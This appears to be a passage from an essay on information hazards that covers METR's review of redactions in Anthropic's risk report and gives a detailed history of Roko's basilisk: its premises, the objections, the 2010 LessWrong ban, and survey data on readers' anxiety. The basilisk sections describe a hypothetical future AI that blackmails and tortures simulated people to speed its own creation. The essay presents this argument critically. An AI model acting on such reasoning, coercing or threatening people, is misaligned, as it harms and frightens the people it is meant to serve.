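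Bostrom replies that calling something a hazard doesn't settle what to do about it. In many cases he thinks the best response is to do nothing, because the benefits of the information are greater and ignorance has its own dangers. Where some response is needed, it doesn't have to be secrecy. If half the facts would mislead people, the remedy may be to publish the other half. Bostrom also argues that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry is an information hazard. Norms of seeking and reporting the truth are valuable and fragile, and every convenient exception could weaken them, so the concept can be used to argue against secrecy as easily as for it.

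This is a good defence of the concept, but it doesn't help an outsider judge a particular claim of danger. An independent reviewer can help more. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

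Readers of these reports know roughly where the redactions are, but they have to trust METR about what was removed. This is a real drawback because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently.

Independent review works here because a reviewer can read the evidence safely. It works much less well for a claim that an idea harms anyone who understands it, because the reviewer would face the same danger as everyone else, like the investigators in Cherniak's story about the Riddle. Whoever makes such a claim has a reason to refuse both publication and review, and a sceptic can test it only by taking the risk.

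## Roko's basilisk described as a harmful idea

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't done enough to bring it about. The argument therefore seemed to endanger anyone who read it. Most people who have examined it think it fails, but it became famous as an idea that harms whoever hears it.

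At the time, Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which wanted to make sure the first superhuman AI would be good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed giving such an AI the goal of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it thought its values through. Roko combined this proposal with Yudkowsky's work on how rational agents should make decisions.

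### The argument, premise by premise

1. A very powerful AI that is benevolent in Yudkowsky's sense may one day exist.
2. It would gain by having threatened people who could have hastened it. More than 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could have saved many of them by arriving sooner.
3. Its way of making decisions lets it act on a threat "made" before it existed, even though the people concerned have already chosen what to do.
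4. Only people who had considered the threat can be moved by it, so they are the only ones it has a reason to punish.

The third premise comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, a player should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the two players are exact copies, they will choose alike, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory to give this answer. Under his theory, an agent should take account of everyone whose choice is bound to match or mirror its own, even if neither choice causes the other.

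The two agents don't have to live at the same time. Suppose Alice lives now, Bob will live later, and Alice knows exactly how Bob's program works. If Bob is programmed to reward her for leaving him money and hurt her for not doing so, she can work this out before he exists, so he can blackmail her without sending a threat. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't hurt her, because that couldn't change what she had done, and she would know this too. Under timeless decision theory, his policy and her prediction of it are linked, so hurting her can look worthwhile. Roko put the AI in Bob's place and the institute's potential donors in Alice's.

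The donors might be long dead by then, but RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki that criticises pseudoscience, explains that the AI could punish simulations of them instead. The threat frightens only people who believe that an accurate copy of them would be them.

The last premise makes the argument seem dangerous to hear. Roko wrote that the future might be one of "fun and plenty" for people who were ignoring the problem, but "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers". He meant people who knew that humanity might be wiped out but gave less than all their disposable income to prevent it. An AI can't influence someone who has never thought of it, so it has no reason to punish her until she reads the argument. RationalWiki compares this to the belief of some theologians that God spares people who never heard the true religion but sends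 those who heard and rejected it to hell.

Roko's proposed way out was to buy a lottery ticket and promise any winnings to AI research. Under the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer would win and keep the promise. He concluded more broadly that nobody should build this kind of AI, and that the institute should choose a goal that ruled out such threats.

### Objections

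Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a benevolent AI would behave this way, because torturing people goes against the human values it is supposed to follow. He put the probability at about zero, and wrote that he would build a different design if he expected one to do it. This argument counters Roko's version, but not a version in which the AI is hostile.

An old objection to Pascal's wager also applies to threats from hostile AIs. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite, but there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, someone who obeys one imagined AI might anger another, such as one that resents having been created. Unless there is a reason to think one AI more likely than the other, the threats are no guide to what to do. According to RationalWiki, Roko himself made this objection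 in 2020.

The AI probably would not gain from the threat either. One commenter on the original post pointed out that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute, not donations. Roko agreed, and said he was on the side of the mob. The novelist Charles Stross objected that if the AI emerged from a long series of self-improving programs, people today would have had very little to do with it. He compared blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother.

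The most familiar objection is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people afterwards, since they would already have given or not given, and torture would only use up resources. This objection succeeds if causal decision theory is right. Someone who accepts timeless decision theory can resist it, because that theory allows agents to keep commitments that no longer benefit them. But even then, the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never carried it out. To rule out a bluff, a person would need to know the AI's reasoning as well as Alice knows Bob's program. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried. This seems to be the strongest objection, since it doesn't depend on which decision theory is correct.

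People can also refuse to give in. Threatening someone who ignores all threats is pointless, and an AI that could predict a person well enough to blackmail her could also predict her refusal. Yudkowsky made this argument in his first reply to Roko. Nobody has formally proved that an ideal agent could accept every good bargain while resisting every threat, and a frightened reader might doubt her own resolve. But she doesn't have to follow a decision theory that gives her terrible results.

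A more down-to-earth objection concerns the simulation. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) argues that the idea of sentient characters in a computer is unsettling, but that one of them having your name is no special reason to be frightened. Someone who agrees might pity her simulated copy but wouldn't pay to protect herself.

### The deletion and the ban

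In his reply, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think in detail about whether superintelligent AIs might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give an AI a motive to carry out the threat. He wrote that he was banning the post so that it wouldn't give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant AIs that motive. He doubted, though, that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmail knew enough to create the motive.

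Within four hours he had deleted the post and all the discussion under it. His notice said that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything else about it was wrong.

In 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit. He wrote that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had feared that some variant might work. He saw no reason to take even a small risk, since he thought reading about the idea could do nobody any good. He compared spreading such ideas to stencilling the deadly picture on walls in Langford's "BLIT". He was also indignant that Roko, who did think the idea might work, had posted it publicly.

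Outsiders can't check what Yudkowsky was thinking in 2010, but his later account fits his original comment, in which he doubted that anyone had the necessary knowledge. In the same comment, however, he told Roko that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and readers could reasonably conclude that he meant Roko's idea.

The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the argument much better known. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* alluded to the argument, and *Slate* ran an article by David Auerbach called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In LessWrong's 2016 reader survey, 323 people said they had read the argument in Roko's post and 314 said they had read it on RationalWiki. In 2018 the argument made celebrity news because a joke about it had brought Elon Musk and the singer Grimes together.

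### Where the name came from

In the months after the deletion, people mostly called it "the Forbidden Post". RationalWiki traces the comparison with a basilisk to a comment on the original post, in which the user jimrandomh noted its similarity to the picture in "BLIT". The full name "Roko's basilisk" first appeared in a comment by another user, cousin_it, on 13 February 2011.

Other accounts trace the name directly to the myth. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* derives it from a creature that destroys its enemies with its stare, and mentions Langford as the writer who popularised the basilisk in science fiction. A few paragraphs later, it describes the creature as killing those who look into its eyes, which again confuses the harmful gaze with the harmful sight.

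The evidence favours Langford's "BLIT" over the mythical beast as the source of the name "basilisk". Jimrandomh made the comparison with Langford before the name existed, and Yudkowsky's Reddit explanation also refers to the story. The picture in Langford's story also suits the argument better than the beast's glance does. It isn't certain that cousin_it had "BLIT" in mind, but the word was already in use. The two derivations are compatible, because the science fiction term itself comes from mythology, according to SF Encyclopedia.

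### How critics described the danger

RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk, which many later accounts rely on, describes the same kind of danger as the motif of harmful sensation, although the body of the 2021 version does not use that phrase and mentions Langford only to explain the name. The article states that "merely knowing about the Basilisk" exposes a person to hypothetical punishment. It also reports that commenters on the post complained that reading it had made their own punishment more likely, and concludes, "So even looking at this idea was harmful." In context, this sentence explains what the commenters believed. RationalWiki itself calls the argument "ridiculously improbable".

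One quotation at the top of the article compares the basilisk to The Game, a joke whose only rule is that you lose whenever you think of it.

According to Auerbach, the argument was dangerous only to people who accepted the theories behind it. He wrote that for someone committed to timeless decision theory, thinking about this kind of trade makes the blackmail more likely, so the problem lies with that person and not with the AI. He thought at least some LessWrong members accepted the premises, which made the argument "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them.

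Others have treated the basilisk as a religious idea. Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), a paper in *Implicit Religion*, compares it with Pascal's wager and studies such thought experiments as implicit religion, meaning secular commitments that take a religious form. West Coast Stat Views more bluntly calls it the story of a vengeful God who casts people into hell. The comparison explains why the idea is frightening, but it doesn't explain the secrecy, because preachers usually spread the threat of hell as widely as they can.

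LessWrong's contributors reply that the ban was a precaution, which critics mistook for belief in Roko's argument. Other users rejected the argument as soon as he posted it, and the ban, which was the main evidence that the site accepted it, also kept members from explaining their views. The contributors also complain that RationalWiki reversed the argument by presenting it as a reason to support AI research, when Roko had meant it as a reason not to build a certain kind of AI. The complaint is partly fair, because RationalWiki's introduction does give that impression, although the article later mentions that Roko wanted to point out a flaw in Yudkowsky's proposal. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), which is also critical of LessWrong, found it unclear how seriously the site's members had taken the idea, and described it as basically a meme for mocking them.

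### Belief and distress

The 2016 survey gives the best available numbers.

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): only because I worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): only because I worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

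The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for LessWrong readers in general. Some of the answers are also unreliable. Eight of the 75 people who called the argument correct had said they didn't know what it was. Although only 331 people reported any anxiety, 804 gave a length of time for their longest spell of worrying. Some of them probably counted any time spent thinking about the argument. Of the 804, 93 reported a day or more, including eight who reported more than a month.

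In response to another question, about 13% of respondents thought that thought experiments like this one were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, more than twice the share who thought Roko's argument was correct. Yudkowsky was therefore not alone in his stated position that this version fails but a related one might not.

Few cases of distress are documented, and people have exaggerated some of them. Roko reported that someone at the Singularity Institute had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares, but that person was worried before the post appeared, so the post can't have been the cause. Auerbach turned this into a claim that Roko had brought several LessWrong users "to the point of breakdown". The software commentator Carl Brown repeated Auerbach's sentence, and West Coast Stat Views quoted him in July 2026. Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 mention nightmares and psychological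 damage, but no breakdowns.

Roko's own distress is better documented. In December 2010 he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and put the chance of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500. RationalWiki's editors received emails from LessWrong readers who couldn't stop worrying even though they knew the idea was silly.

A more extreme case came to wide attention in 2025, when *The New York Times* wrote about Ziz LaSota, leader of a group known as the Zizians. In a blog passage quoted on Wikipedia, LaSota wrote that she had become convinced that hostile AIs would join forces to torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

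LaSota's belief reverses Roko's argument, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. The belief is evidence that someone took a threat of this kind seriously, but not of how much Roko's post contributed.

### How well the comparison fits

The supposed harm and the documented harm are different, and they fit the motif of harmful sensation to different degrees.

Reading a forum post is an ordinary act, but the supposed harm to the reader is a punishment that an AI would later decide to inflict. Medusa's victim, by contrast, turns to stone without anyone deciding it. Roko's reader is more like Lot's wife on the usual reading of her story, in which a god punishes her for looking. The reader is also like a blackmail victim, who may still refuse to pay.

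Yudkowsky compared the basilisk to the *Necronomicon*, the forbidden book in Lovecraft's stories. He wrote that you would need fairly detailed knowledge of the monster Cthulhu before Cthulhu started trying to eat your soul. If he is right, even understanding the basilisk argument wouldn't be enough to put a reader in danger.

The documented harm is worry, which can occur even if the AI is never built and the argument is unsound. If understanding counts as part of perceiving, as it must for Monty Python's deadly joke, then worry comes closer to the motif. But the joke kills everyone who gets it, whereas most of the survey's respondents knew Roko's argument and reported no anxiety. To be worried, a reader also has to take the threat seriously, and can reject one of the argument's premises instead. Viewers of Langford's pictures have no such chance, because the pictures reach the brain before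 they can be refused.

A commenter in LessWrong's *Todays xkcd* (2014) made a similar distinction, writing that the harm in much cosmic horror comes from "drawing a particular conclusion", whereas in the motif of harmful sensation it comes from seeing something. That describes the worried readers well, except that some people seem to have been uneasy without drawing the conclusion. Another LessWrong user guessed that fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, and that a larger number avoided it just in case, because of Yudkowsky's reaction. Those who avoided it were responding to a report of danger, like the children who fell ill after the news about *Pokémon*.

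In the survey, anxiety about the basilisk was more common among autistic respondents, and much more common among those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. This doesn't show that the argument has a special effect on them, since people with these conditions may worry more about many things.

The two harms also call for opposite precautions. If the danger were punishment, it would make sense to keep people from hearing the argument. But someone who has already heard it and is worried would benefit from hearing the objections, and the discussions that LessWrong's moderators deleted contained many of them. RationalWiki's editors wrote their article because individual readers kept asking them for help. The article includes a section of counterarguments for worried readers and a suggestion that anyone still anxious after reading them talk to a therapist.
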